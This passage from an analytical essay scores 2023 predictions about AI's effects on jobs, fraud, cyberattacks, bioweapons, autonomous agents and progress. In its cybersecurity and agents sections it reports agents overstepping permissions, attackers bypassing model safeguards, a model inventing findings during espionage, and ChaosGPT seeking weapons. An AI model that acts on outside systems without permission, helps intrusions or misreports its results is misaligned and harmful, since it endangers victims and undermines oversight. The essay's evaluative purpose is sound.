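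On a strict reading, the prediction comes true only if software takes over the work of 7,800 back-office employees at IBM by the deadline. A charitable grader would accept a substantial fall in back-office staff, because "could easily see" describes a possibility. IBM's total headcount would not settle the question on either reading, since the company could hire programmers while leaving clerks' jobs unfilled. The verdict is **still open**.

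BT, the British telecoms company, announced larger cuts on 18 May. Morningstar's *BT Slashes Jobs, Profits and Shares Fall* (2023) reports that it planned to cut its workforce from 130,000 to between 75,000 and 90,000 by the financial years 2028 to 2030. The 130,000 includes contractors, according to TelecomTV's *BT to cut up to 55,000 jobs in AI-enabled efficiency drive*. BBC's *BT to cut 55,000 jobs* reports that up to a fifth of the cuts (at most 11,000 of the 55,000 jobs in the headlines) would come in customer services, where AI and other technologies would replace staff.

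BT's plan is also **still open**. BT decides how many people it employs, so it can meet its target whether or not AI works well, for example by ending contracts. A grader in 2030 could mark the plan as fulfilled from the headcount alone, but would need to know who did each job before and what does it now to attribute any of the cuts to AI.

### Has AI raised unemployment?

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argued that AI would not cause unemployment at all. His essay *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* came out in early March 2023, when Fortune (2023) reported on it. He based his argument on regulation rather than the usual economic claim that new technology creates new jobs. In health care, education and housing, he wrote, licensing rules, cartels and government control already stop technology from lowering prices. He argued that because prices in these regulated sectors keep rising while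 televisions get cheaper, the sectors take up a growing share of the economy, eventually 99%. He concluded that AI "cannot cause overall unemployment to rise", because it is "already illegal across most of the economy".

Even if he is right about prices, this argument has a gap, because a sector can take a growing share of spending just by charging more, without hiring anyone. Suppose lightly regulated companies employ 30% of all workers and AI lets them cut a quarter of their staff. Then 7.5% of the workforce loses its jobs, and unemployment rises unless hospitals, schools or new businesses hire those people. Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, made a more modest claim and had a better precedent for it. In April, *Why I'm not worried about AI causing mass unemployment* (Lee, 2023) compared AI with ordinary software, which had not taken over the whole economy either.

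*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most recent large set of evidence. It uses records from the US payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure, using the scores from Eloundou's team. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed group. Firms that closed are missing from the sample, so both figures probably overstate growth in the wider economy, but neither shows any sign of mass job losses.

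The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, studies the mix of occupations in the US workforce. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the occupations most at risk would employ fewer people. After 33 months, the lab found a broadly stable labour market, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reports that the mix was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that this began before AI was in wide use, and that exposure to AI had no visible relation to employment or unemployment. A further analysis had the same result, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. This kind of test could easily miss harm to a small group, such as people looking for their first job.

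Another weakness of comparing exposed occupations with others is that the exposed ones may have changed for reasons unrelated to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, avoided part of this problem by finding out which workers used chatbots. They surveyed Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks, journalists and customer support staff. The second round, in late 2024, had 25,000 respondents at 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation.

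The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in average pay among people who adopted chatbots with the change among similar people who did not. If adopters' pay rose by 5% and the others' by 4%, the estimated effect would be one percentage point. The study's estimates for pay and hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. The result was much the same for people who used chatbots every day, and there was no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not differ from the rest in how many people they hired or let go.

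The survey also suggests why chatbots had so little effect. Among chatbot users, 85% spent the time they saved on other tasks. Chatbots also created new work for some users, such as checking what the chatbot wrote. About 17% of users reported such work where employers promoted chatbots, and 8% where they did not.

However, the Danish records end in December 2024, before much of the progress in AI agents. The comparison would also miss any harm that affected users and non-users alike. If small businesses began doing their bookkeeping with AI, accountants could lose clients whether or not they used chatbots themselves.

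The survey does show that Andreessen was wrong to argue that AI was illegal across most of the economy. Teachers, accountants, financial advisers and legal professionals were among the 11 occupations, and most employers in the group had introduced chatbots in some form. Even where employers did nothing to promote them, about 40% of workers had used one on the job.

Andreessen's conclusion about total employment is **still open**, as is the fear of mass unemployment that he was answering. He said "cannot" without a time limit, and the headline version of the Goldman Sachs figure, 300 million jobs within a decade, has until 2033. So far the evidence favours Andreessen and Lee. A 2023 prediction that AI would visibly reduce total US employment by mid-2026 would have been wrong.

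### Productivity and the share of pay

In the third quarter of 2026, US output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year before, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that November in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Employee pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, according to official figures cited in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026). That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Both figures are consistent with machines doing more of the work and their owners keeping the proceeds, but they don't establish that this is happening.

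Neither figure isolates the effect of AI. Output per hour rises when AI saves time, but also when factories buy better equipment, unproductive companies close, or sales recover before employers start hiring again. Growth of 2.1% was at the low end of the range for the previous two years, so there was no sudden jump. Hatzius and colleagues had estimated that AI could raise annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, from a recent average of 1.5% to roughly 3%. The 2026 figure is lower than that, but it does not refute their estimate, because they expected the boost only after about half of businesses had adopted AI.

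Pay can fall as a share of gross domestic income while employment and wages both rise. If total pay grows by 3% and total income by 5%, a share of 50% drops to about 49%. The rest of gross domestic income includes profits, rents, some taxes, and an allowance for wear on buildings and equipment. A boom in data centres increases that allowance, because computer chips lose their value quickly, so AI could lower pay's share without replacing any workers. To connect either figure to job losses, economists would need to compare companies or workers that differ mainly in their use of AI, as Humlum and Vestergaard did.

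### Fewer openings for young workers

The national totals hide a large change among people early in their careers. In the ADP records, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%.

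The 19% gap among young workers opened because employers hired fewer newcomers into exposed jobs. Young people already in those jobs left or lost them less often than before. Total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. The overall figures barely moved because workers of this age are less than a tenth of the sample.

AI's role in this is disputed. Iscenko and Millet (2026), in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy institute, called the diagnosis of AI displacement "flawed". Much of the debate is about interest rates, which rose steeply in 2022 and may have discouraged hiring, and about timing, since trends in the exposed occupations already differed from those in other occupations before many companies used AI.

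Brynjolfsson's team answered both points in February 2026, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They found that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. On timing, they conceded that declines before 2024 were probably due at least partly to other causes. When they compared more and less exposed young workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of any company-wide slowdown, the decline became significant only in 2024.

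Their August 2026 revision shows how much the gap changes when they control for other factors. The table compares employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth. The 95% ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Allowing for | Gap in growth, percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 | −25 to −11 |
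| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a college education | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Allowing for interest rates barely changes the gap, so that objection looks weak. Education is a more serious objection, because allowing for it halves the gap and the range then includes zero. Employers may have become less interested in young graduates in general, for reasons unrelated to AI. But language models are particularly good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so allowing for education may remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. They also found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which suggests that education is not the whole explanation.

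They also found that young people's employment fell where people mostly use the chatbot Claude to do a task for them, but not where they mostly use it for help with their own work, as one would expect if AI were the cause. However, the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the researchers add that their within-firm estimates have become more sensitive to the choice of method, and they describe the whole pattern as suggestive, not as proof of cause.

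The Danish results are the strongest reason to doubt that chatbots are replacing beginners. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations, but it was no steeper at workplaces that had adopted chatbots. If chatbots were the cause, those employers should have cut back more. The two studies may not conflict, however. The within-firm decline in the United States became clear only in 2024, the last year of the Danish data, and the American gap has widened since. Employers might also hire fewer beginners because they expect AI to do the work later, which would lead companies that had not yet adopted it to cut back too.

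Other research from 2026 leaves the question unsettled. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite two studies. Tucker found a similar pattern by age and industry in US government records. Hyman and co-authors found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers in California, which would differ from the pattern in the ADP records, where employers hired less but did not dismiss more people.

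A prediction that employers would hire fewer young people for entry-level work in exposed jobs would have **held up**, but whether AI is the cause is **still open**. Few forecasters from early 2023 deserve much credit on either point, because the well-known numbers covered workers of all ages. Krishna came closest. He expected IBM to shrink its back office by slowing recruitment, which is how exposed occupations have been losing young workers.

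### From exposure to employment: software developers

Estimating job losses from an exposure score takes several assumptions, as software development shows. In the ratings by Eloundou's team, programming was the skill most strongly associated with high exposure. Hatzius and colleagues estimated that AI could do 29% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations. If that figure holds for developers and every employer makes full use of AI, a team of 100 could produce the same software with 71 people, and 29 jobs would be at risk.

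But cheaper software may lead customers to order more of it. If x is the share of work that AI takes over and g is the growth in the amount of software people buy, employment is multiplied by (1 − x)(1 + g). If x is 0.29, the team keeps all 100 jobs if output grows by 41%. If companies automate only half of what they could, x is 0.145, and growth of 17% is enough. The exposure score gives at most a value for x, not g, so a profession with that score could shrink or grow.

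The evidence is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a "precipitous decline" in the employment of young American developers, which they attribute to several causes. The gap between exposed and less exposed young workers remains when the researchers leave out all computer occupations, so it is not limited to developers. By the end of 2024, developers in Denmark who used chatbots had earned and worked about as much as those who did not. The 2023 estimates give a developer aged 23 and one aged 45 the same exposure score, so nobody could have used them to predict that the younger one would have more trouble finding a job.

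## Cyberattacks, scams, biological weapons and autonomous agents

Language models can help both developers and criminals write software. In spring and summer 2023, police, academics and company heads predicted that criminals would use these models to defraud people, break into computers and perhaps make biological weapons. Others feared that agents would cause harm without human direction. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 had been much better at phishing than at hacking or acting on its own. Someone could correctly predict one of these harms but be wrong about its date or scale.

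### Scams

The first warnings were about scams. On 9 March 2023, New Scientist (2023) reported that Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign were concerned that criminals would use ChatGPT to produce personalised phishing emails quickly. On 27 March, Europol, the European Union's police agency, similarly predicted that fraudsters would write more messages, faster, and sound convincing even with a basic grasp of English. Until then, bad grammar had often exposed them.

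*Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes*, an August 2023 survey of research, describes an experiment in which Hazell had OpenAI's models write personalised emails of this kind to 600 British members of parliament, using their Wikipedia articles as background. Hazell estimated that Anthropic's Claude could write 1,000 such emails in about two hours for $10, or one cent each. That figure covers only the cost of writing the emails and doesn't show how many recipients would fall for them.

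In *LLMs and Phishing*, the security specialists Schneier and Raghavan (2023) thought that people who tested whether ChatGPT wrote better scam emails were missing the larger risk. Most scammers already get enough replies. Most of their effort goes into talking each victim into sending money, which can take weeks or months. Schneier and Raghavan cited the researcher Cormac Herley, who explained in 2012 that scammers kept sending absurd emails about Nigerian princes because only very gullible people reply to them, so the scammers waste little time on people who will back out.

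A made-up example shows why cheap conversation would matter more than cheap email. Suppose each conversation costs a scammer $100 in labour, and each victim who pays loses $5,000. An obvious scam draws 20 replies and one victim, while a convincing one draws 200 replies and two victims. Now suppose a chatbot cuts the cost of a conversation to $5.

| Type of email | Replies | Takings | Profit with human labour | Profit with a chatbot |
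|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious scam | 20 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $4,900 |
| Convincing scam | 200 | $10,000 | −$10,000 | $9,000 |

A convincing scam email loses money when people have to handle the replies, because too many sensible recipients answer it. Using a chatbot instead makes the convincing email more profitable than an obvious one, and makes it worth pursuing people who would have ignored the Nigerian prince. Schneier and Raghavan therefore expected a change in who gets targeted as well as in the number of scams. They also thought that a model's tendency to make things up confidently, a fault in most uses, would help a scammer. They predicted that one person with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of scams at once, and that scams would become "more profitable than ever", but expected defences to catch up eventually.

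Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, wrote in September 2026 that criminals had for some time been using generative models to write phishing messages, translate fraudulent campaigns and impersonate people. Kang's team and Europol had predicted that criminals would use models this way, and the prediction **held up**. Neither gave a date, but both were describing a near-term danger, and the tools they had in mind were already on sale.

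The scale is much harder to judge. The losses Americans reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose by about half in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month. They then grew by just over a fifth in 2023 and by a third in 2024, rising about 60% over the two years, from $10.3 billion to $16.6 billion. Losses grew more slowly after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, although one would expect faster growth if language models had transformed fraud.

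The figures for individual categories are also inconclusive. Losses to investment fraud, which includes many of the long confidence tricks that Schneier and Raghavan described, roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024, to $6.6 billion, but they had already more than doubled between 2021 and 2022. Reported losses to romance scams fell slightly, although chatbots should be especially useful for keeping up long, affectionate conversations with victims. Complaints about phishing fell by about a third. Criminals may have sent fewer phishing messages, or better-written messages may have fooled people who never realised it and so didn't complain.

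The FBI's totals for those years do not separate victims who talked to software from those who talked to a person, so the claim that models would make scams more profitable than ever **cannot be scored**. Police could collect better evidence by checking how much of the conversation in seized scam operations came from a model. Another sign would be a fall in the number of people whom criminal gangs in Asia hold and force to run scams, since Schneier and Raghavan suggested that gangs might stop needing this labour. Gangs that still hold captive workers presumably find that software cannot yet replace them.

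### Automated break-ins

People who warned about hacking in 2023 made two claims that are easy to confuse. The first was that models would let unskilled people carry out attacks. Europol, for example, called ChatGPT an invaluable resource for a would-be criminal with little technical knowledge, because it could produce basic malicious code. The second was that models would automate attacks so that a skilled group could do more with fewer people, which might happen years before models helped beginners.

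The best-known case so far involved experts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work and that people made a handful of decisions in each intrusion. The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, which hindered the operators because they had to check its results.

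Anthropic is the only source for most of this. Outside security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for them to check its account, and the 80–90% figure depends on how one divides an intrusion into tasks. The company also had mixed incentives, because the story made its product look powerful but showed that spies had got past its safeguards. Even if the true share was only half, an AI model did much of the work in a real espionage campaign two and a half years after the first warnings.

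The first such case reported to Spain's regulator was smaller. The AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* (2026) describes a breach in which an attacker used an agent based on a well-known language model to get into an organisation's system. The agent altered personal data and gained access to invoices. The agency stressed that it was relying on the victim's notification, which it had yet to analyse, and that one case does not establish a trend. But it took the case as a sign that AI-supported attacks were no longer only a theoretical risk to personal data.

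Nobody has said how skilled the Spanish attacker was, so the case doesn't show whether beginners benefit. Simon Phillips of the security company CybaVerse, quoted by Muncaster (2026) in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*, thought the attack implied that someone had bypassed an advanced model's safeguards. He also said that "too much hype around AI capabilities" made it hard for organisations to know what to defend against.

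Later attacks hit larger targets. On 30 November 2026, Canada announced that it had detected intruders in government networks who appeared to be using AI tools. The Irish Times' *Canada latest target in wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the intruders breached a system that issues export permits for goods including nuclear reactors. The European Commission and a British government department had also recently suffered AI-assisted attacks, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

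"AI-assisted" can describe anything from a translated email to a fully automated intrusion. The Canadian government did not name a culprit or say whether the intruders had stolen anything. Its cyber security centre said that many of the underlying techniques were well known and that AI helped attackers find and use weaknesses faster, according to Bot Mutiny's *Canada AI-Enabled Cyberattack on Government Networks* (2026). The Spanish regulator had reached nearly the same conclusion, that AI adds speed, scale and adaptability to known threats without creating new ones, according to Vázquez Paredes's *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado* (2026).

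### The test network that fell at the first attempt

Investigators of real attacks rarely learn how much of the work a model did, but tests can measure this directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds imitation company networks and has models attack them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one of these networks, which was small and weakly defended.

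The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It imitates a company that produces sensitive commercial research. In the earlier networks, the designers had planted a weakness for models to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the results.

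| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The figures in most headlines, just over five hours and about $50, come from a single run. The median is a better guide to what an attacker could expect. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could be below 100%, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, is far too large to be luck.

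The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its test networks. They worked more like a researcher facing an unfamiliar system, whereas the usual fear in 2023 was that a model would give a criminal a ready-made program.

The network had no human defenders, who might have noticed and stopped a 15-hour attack. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were also switched off, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help from the models. The institute nevertheless regards the results as the minimum the models can do, because their behaviour suggested abilities that the test did not measure. If a model that anyone can download reaches this level, its users will not have to get past any safeguards.

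The result also came sooner than expected to the specialists who had designed the test, and surprised them even though they were forecasting only months ahead. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that nobody had expected a model to beat Zero Energy until 2027. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

The claim that language models would automate attacks **held up**. Models carried out attacks first with people making the main decisions and then, in tests, without anyone making them. The 2023 forecasters get no credit for timing because they gave no date. The claim that models would let unskilled people attack is **still open**. A model broke into a network for $168, which strongly suggests that a beginner using a copy without safeguards could do serious damage, but the known attacks do not show how many beginners have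 done so. A fair test would give novices and experts the same task, with and without a model, and compare how much each group improved.

### More flaws, but not a larger share exploited

If automated attacks had become common, records of software flaws should show the damage. A reported flaw usually receives a number in a public catalogue. The security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new entries between January and mid-November 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the flood to people searching for flaws with AI.

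His estimate is based on judgement rather than a count. VulnCheck could attribute only 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery for the first half of the year. The true number is probably much higher because researchers don't have to disclose how they found a flaw, but nobody knows by how much.

Attackers have used few of these flaws. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the share of flaws with known attacks has stayed at about 1.4%. Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reports that attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who made the count, concluded in July that AI was helping defenders strengthen software more than it was helping attackers.

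Even if criminals keep exploiting only 1.4% of flaws, attacks increase as the number of flaws grows. VulnCheck counted nearly 500 exploited flaws by the end of June and 1,363 by mid-November. If both counts follow the same rules, the pace rose from about 80 a month through June to about 190 a month afterward. Google uses a narrower definition but also found an increase. It counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). The monthly average rose by about two-thirds.

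The 1.4% is also likely to grow for flaws published in 2026, because attackers have had little time to use the most recent ones. In the first half of 2026, the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers may not use a flaw published in November until the following year.

The shorter delay between the announcement of a flaw and its exploitation is probably the clearest sign that AI is helping attackers. When a company repairs a flaw, attackers can study the repair to find the weakness, and anyone who has not yet installed it is exposed. Google's researchers think that criminals may be using models mainly to study repairs and public warnings, and less to discover new flaws. In February 2026, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in a widely used product. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the announcement,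 and five more groups were doing so within the week. The agent's work was defensive, but its discovery left users who were slow to update worse off for a time.

Other figures suggest the opposite. Of the flaws exploited in the first half of 2026, about 23% were attacked on or before the day they were published, down from 29% in 2025. That share should have risen if attackers were using models to find secret flaws on a large scale. The number of flaws attacked within a month of publication stayed at roughly 200 while the catalogue grew rapidly.

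Neither share measures harm, because one flaw in a popular product can affect more people than a thousand flaws in abandoned software. The records may also miss the kind of attack that models make newly worthwhile. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argued that human hackers concentrate on products with millions of users because finding a flaw takes so much work, whereas models could find thousands of easy flaws in products with only thousands of users each. Small companies are less likely to investigate a break-in, so attacks on them may never reach VulnCheck's list. They were writing in May 2025, with two more years of evidence than Europol had, and conceded that some of these attacks were still too expensive to use widely.

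A 2023 prediction that AI would greatly increase the number of exploited software flaws by the end of 2026 would have been **partly right**. The number has risen, but far less than the models' abilities would suggest. Criminals already knew of more flaws than they could use, and many organisations take weeks to install fixes, so even attackers with modest skills could usually break in.

### Biological weapons

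Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the most precise warning about biology. On 25 July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that some of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon was not available in textbooks or through a search engine. Anthropic had found in tests that models could supply parts of it, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from those models, he saw "a substantial risk" that within two to three years they would supply all the missing pieces. He warned that this would let many more people carry out large attacks unless companies and governments put safeguards in place.

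This forecast is better than most from 2023 because it names an ability and a period, which ended in July 2026. But "substantial risk" could mean 10% or 60%, and the forecast about attacks applies only if there are no safeguards. We should therefore judge what models can do separately from what people have done with them.

Researchers test this ability by measuring uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they have a model as well as the internet. If 20% of one group succeed with the internet alone and 30% of a similar group succeed with a model too, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Without the internet-only group, a tester might credit the model with information that anyone could have looked up.

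In January 2024 RAND, an American research institute, reported a trial that found no statistically significant difference between the attack plans teams wrote with and without a language model. The same month, OpenAI published a trial with 50 biologists and 50 students. Participants with access to GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate and complete answers than those without it, but the difference could have been due to chance. Both trials took place less than a year after Amodei's testimony, well before his deadline.

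By May 2025, the results of written tests had changed. In a trial by Anthropic, people who used a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals scored about two and a half times as high on a written plan as people who had only the internet. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out a dangerous level of help and switched on stronger safeguards. OpenAI took a similar step in July, two years after the testimony. Both companies described the decision as a precaution, and neither said it had proof that its model could guide a beginner through the whole process.

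Written plans leave out the practical skill that laboratory work demands. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether language models help beginners with such work. It had 153 beginners attempt a series of harmless laboratory tasks over several weeks, and randomly assigned some to have access to language models and the rest to have only the internet. About 5% of the people with models completed the core series, compared with about 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so a modest benefit is plausible, but not one large enough to turn beginners into competent biologists. The study used models from mid-2025, and the stronger models of 2026 might produce a different result.

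Amodei's forecast about ability **partly held up**. Models came to supply much more of the relevant knowledge, and roughly when he expected, since AI companies began to treat the ability he forecast as a serious possibility 22 to 24 months after he spoke. The published trials do not show that models supplied everything a beginner would need. The companies' caution is weaker evidence than a trial result because Amodei ran one of them and could help make his forecast come true by announcing a precaution, so he deserves somewhat less credit for it.

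No large biological attack made with a model's help is publicly known. This is only weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated, because such attacks were rare before language models existed. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in 1993 but failed, despite having money and trained scientists. If a large attack normally happened once in 50 years, the chance of seeing none between July 2023 and December 2026 would be about 93%. If models had doubled that rate, the chance would still be about 87%.

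Amodei's warning about attacks also assumed that nobody would install safeguards, but the leading companies did. FAR.AI's jailbreak tests in 2026 found strong protection on Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models and little on some others, including those that anyone can download. Amodei's condition was therefore only partly met, and the claim about attacks **cannot be scored**. A better forecast would have stated the uplift he expected in a specified trial and the chance of an attack if models of that strength became freely available without safeguards.

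### Agents acting alone

In all of these cases, a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. The fear of rogue agents is about programs that pursue a harmful goal without step-by-step human guidance. It became a popular topic in April 2023 because of Auto-GPT, a free program that users gave a goal and left running. Auto-GPT repeatedly prompted GPT-4 for the next step, carried it out with tools such as web search, and fed back the result.

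Auto-GPT could do little beyond collecting information, writing files and running simple code. On longer tasks it often repeated itself or lost track of the goal while continuing to run up charges for its user. An anonymous user set up a version called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. ChaosGPT harmed nobody, though it searched the web for powerful weapons, posted threats on Twitter and tried to recruit another chatbot, which refused.

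People drew opposite conclusions from these experiments. Those who were worried thought ChaosGPT showed that someone would give a capable agent a terrible goal as soon as one existed, if only as a joke. Yoshua Bengio developed this concern in a May 2023 essay on how rogue AIs might arise. He defined a rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large part of humanity. He argued that someone might build one on purpose, or that developers might create one by accident if they gave a very capable system a goal that did not quite match what they wanted. His argument applied only if systems became much more capable than Auto-GPT, so Auto-GPT's failures could not count against it.

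Sceptics saw the failures as a sign of a deeper limit. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had argued in March 2023 that errors accumulate as a language model writes. If each word has a chance e of making the answer wrong, the chance that an answer of n words is correct is (1 − e)^n, which shrinks quickly as n grows. By the same reasoning, an agent with a 1% chance of error at each step would finish a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

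The formula assumes that a single error is fatal. This was nearly true of Auto-GPT, which seldom noticed its mistakes. It is not true of an agent that tests its own work, discards a failed idea and tries another, as the models did in the Zero Energy network. They worked for many hours without human help and succeeded in every completed run. The sceptics' forecast that accumulating errors would keep agents from finishing long tasks **failed**. They described the agents of April 2023 accurately but treated their weakness as permanent.

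That objection failed, but this does not prove Bengio right, because a very capable agent can still do what its user asks, as the one in the Spanish breach apparently did. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in 2026 agents under test acted on outside systems without permission. A 2023 prediction that agents would one day overstep their instructions in the real world would therefore have **held up**.

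Bengio's larger claim is **still open**. He set no deadline for a rogue AI, and no AI has yet come close to harming a large part of humanity. People can now test whether agents overstep their limits less often as developers improve training and supervision. If the rate falls while agents grow more capable, that would be evidence that a rogue AI is less likely to arise by accident. It would not reduce the risk of someone creating one deliberately, because the next person to set up a ChaosGPT could choose a far stronger model.

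## How fast the technology would advance

Auto-GPT lost track of what it was doing on long tasks, and whether later agents would too depended on how fast the models improved. Forecasters in 2023 disagreed widely about that. The entrepreneur Siqi Chen wrote that within three years "you will either be dead or have a god as a servant". The economist Robin Hanson expected AI to need "centuries" to overtake people at almost all tasks. Jessica Taylor recorded both remarks in *2023 in AI predictions*, along with several of the claims below.

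The table lists the claims in order of deadline. For claims still open, the last column also shows which way the evidence leans.

| Forecaster and date | Wording | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jessica Taylor, 2023 | On a word puzzle: "something nearby that's easy for humans won't be solved" | July 2025 | Models solved such puzzles | failed |
| Ajeya Cotra, August 2023 | The largest training run "will probably cross $1 billion by 2025" | Start or end of 2025 | Depends on how one counts the cost | cannot be scored |
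| Dario Amodei, August 2023 | In an hour's talk, a model is "basically like a generally well educated human" | August 2026 | True of most ordinary conversation | held up on a charitable reading |
| Elon Musk, November 2023 | A novel as good as J.K. Rowling's, new physics or new technology in "less than 3 years" | November 2026 | New algorithms, but no such novel | partly held up |
| Siqi Chen, about November 2023 | "dead or have a god as a servant" | About November 2026 | Neither | failed |
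| Mustafa Suleyman, about December 2023 | An agent will "quite likely" do most steps of creating and selling a product | About December 2028 | Agents finish long computer tasks alone | still open, leans towards him |
| Bryan Caplan, January 2023 | A bet that no AI will get an A on five of his six latest midterms | January 2029 | GPT-4 got an A on two midterms in 2023 | still open, leans strongly against him |
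| Jacob Steinhardt, June 2023 | "superhuman coding, hacking, and mathematical abilities" | 2030 | Close in all three | still open, leans strongly towards him |
| Jacob Steinhardt, June 2023 | 50% chance of beating the median professor on five random theorems | 2030 | AI has proved much harder theorems | still open, leans strongly towards a win for the AI |
| Brian Chau, 2023 | "AI progress in general is slowing down or close to slowing down" | None given | Fast progress continued | failed |
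| Brian Chau, 2023 | AGI "<5% by 2043" | 2043 | Progress much faster than he assumed | still open, his figure looks too low |
| Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, June 2023 | Transformative AGI by 2043 is "0.4% likely" | January 2043 | Software is ahead of their assumptions | still open, their figure looks too low |
| Robin Hanson, 2023 | "Centuries" | After 2200 | Many mental tasks have already fallen | still open, leans against him |

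### Forecasts that have come due

Taylor's puzzle asked for 20 words in which exactly two words appear twice in a row and exactly two appear three times in a row. A person can solve it by writing the repeats, which fill ten places, and adding ten different words. In one attempt, a chatbot produced only 18 words. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor attributed her error to underestimating progress, "especially from reasoning models". Developers train these models to write out their reasoning at length before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one in September 2024, more than a year after most of the claims in the table.

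Cotra predicted on Planned Obsolescence that higher spending would produce another leap in ability like the one from early 2022 to 2023. The leap came, but her figure of $1 billion is hard to check because companies rarely publish the cost of a training run, and that cost can be counted in several ways. Chau (2023), in *Diminishing returns in machine learning*, quotes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis for a model with a trillion adjustable connections. Training it would cost about $300 million at hourly rates, but buying the 100,000 chips would cost a few billion dollars. The run would therefore fall well short of Cotra's figure if measured by hourly charges and far exceed it if measured by the price of the hardware. Cotra did not say which she meant, so her forecast **cannot be scored**.

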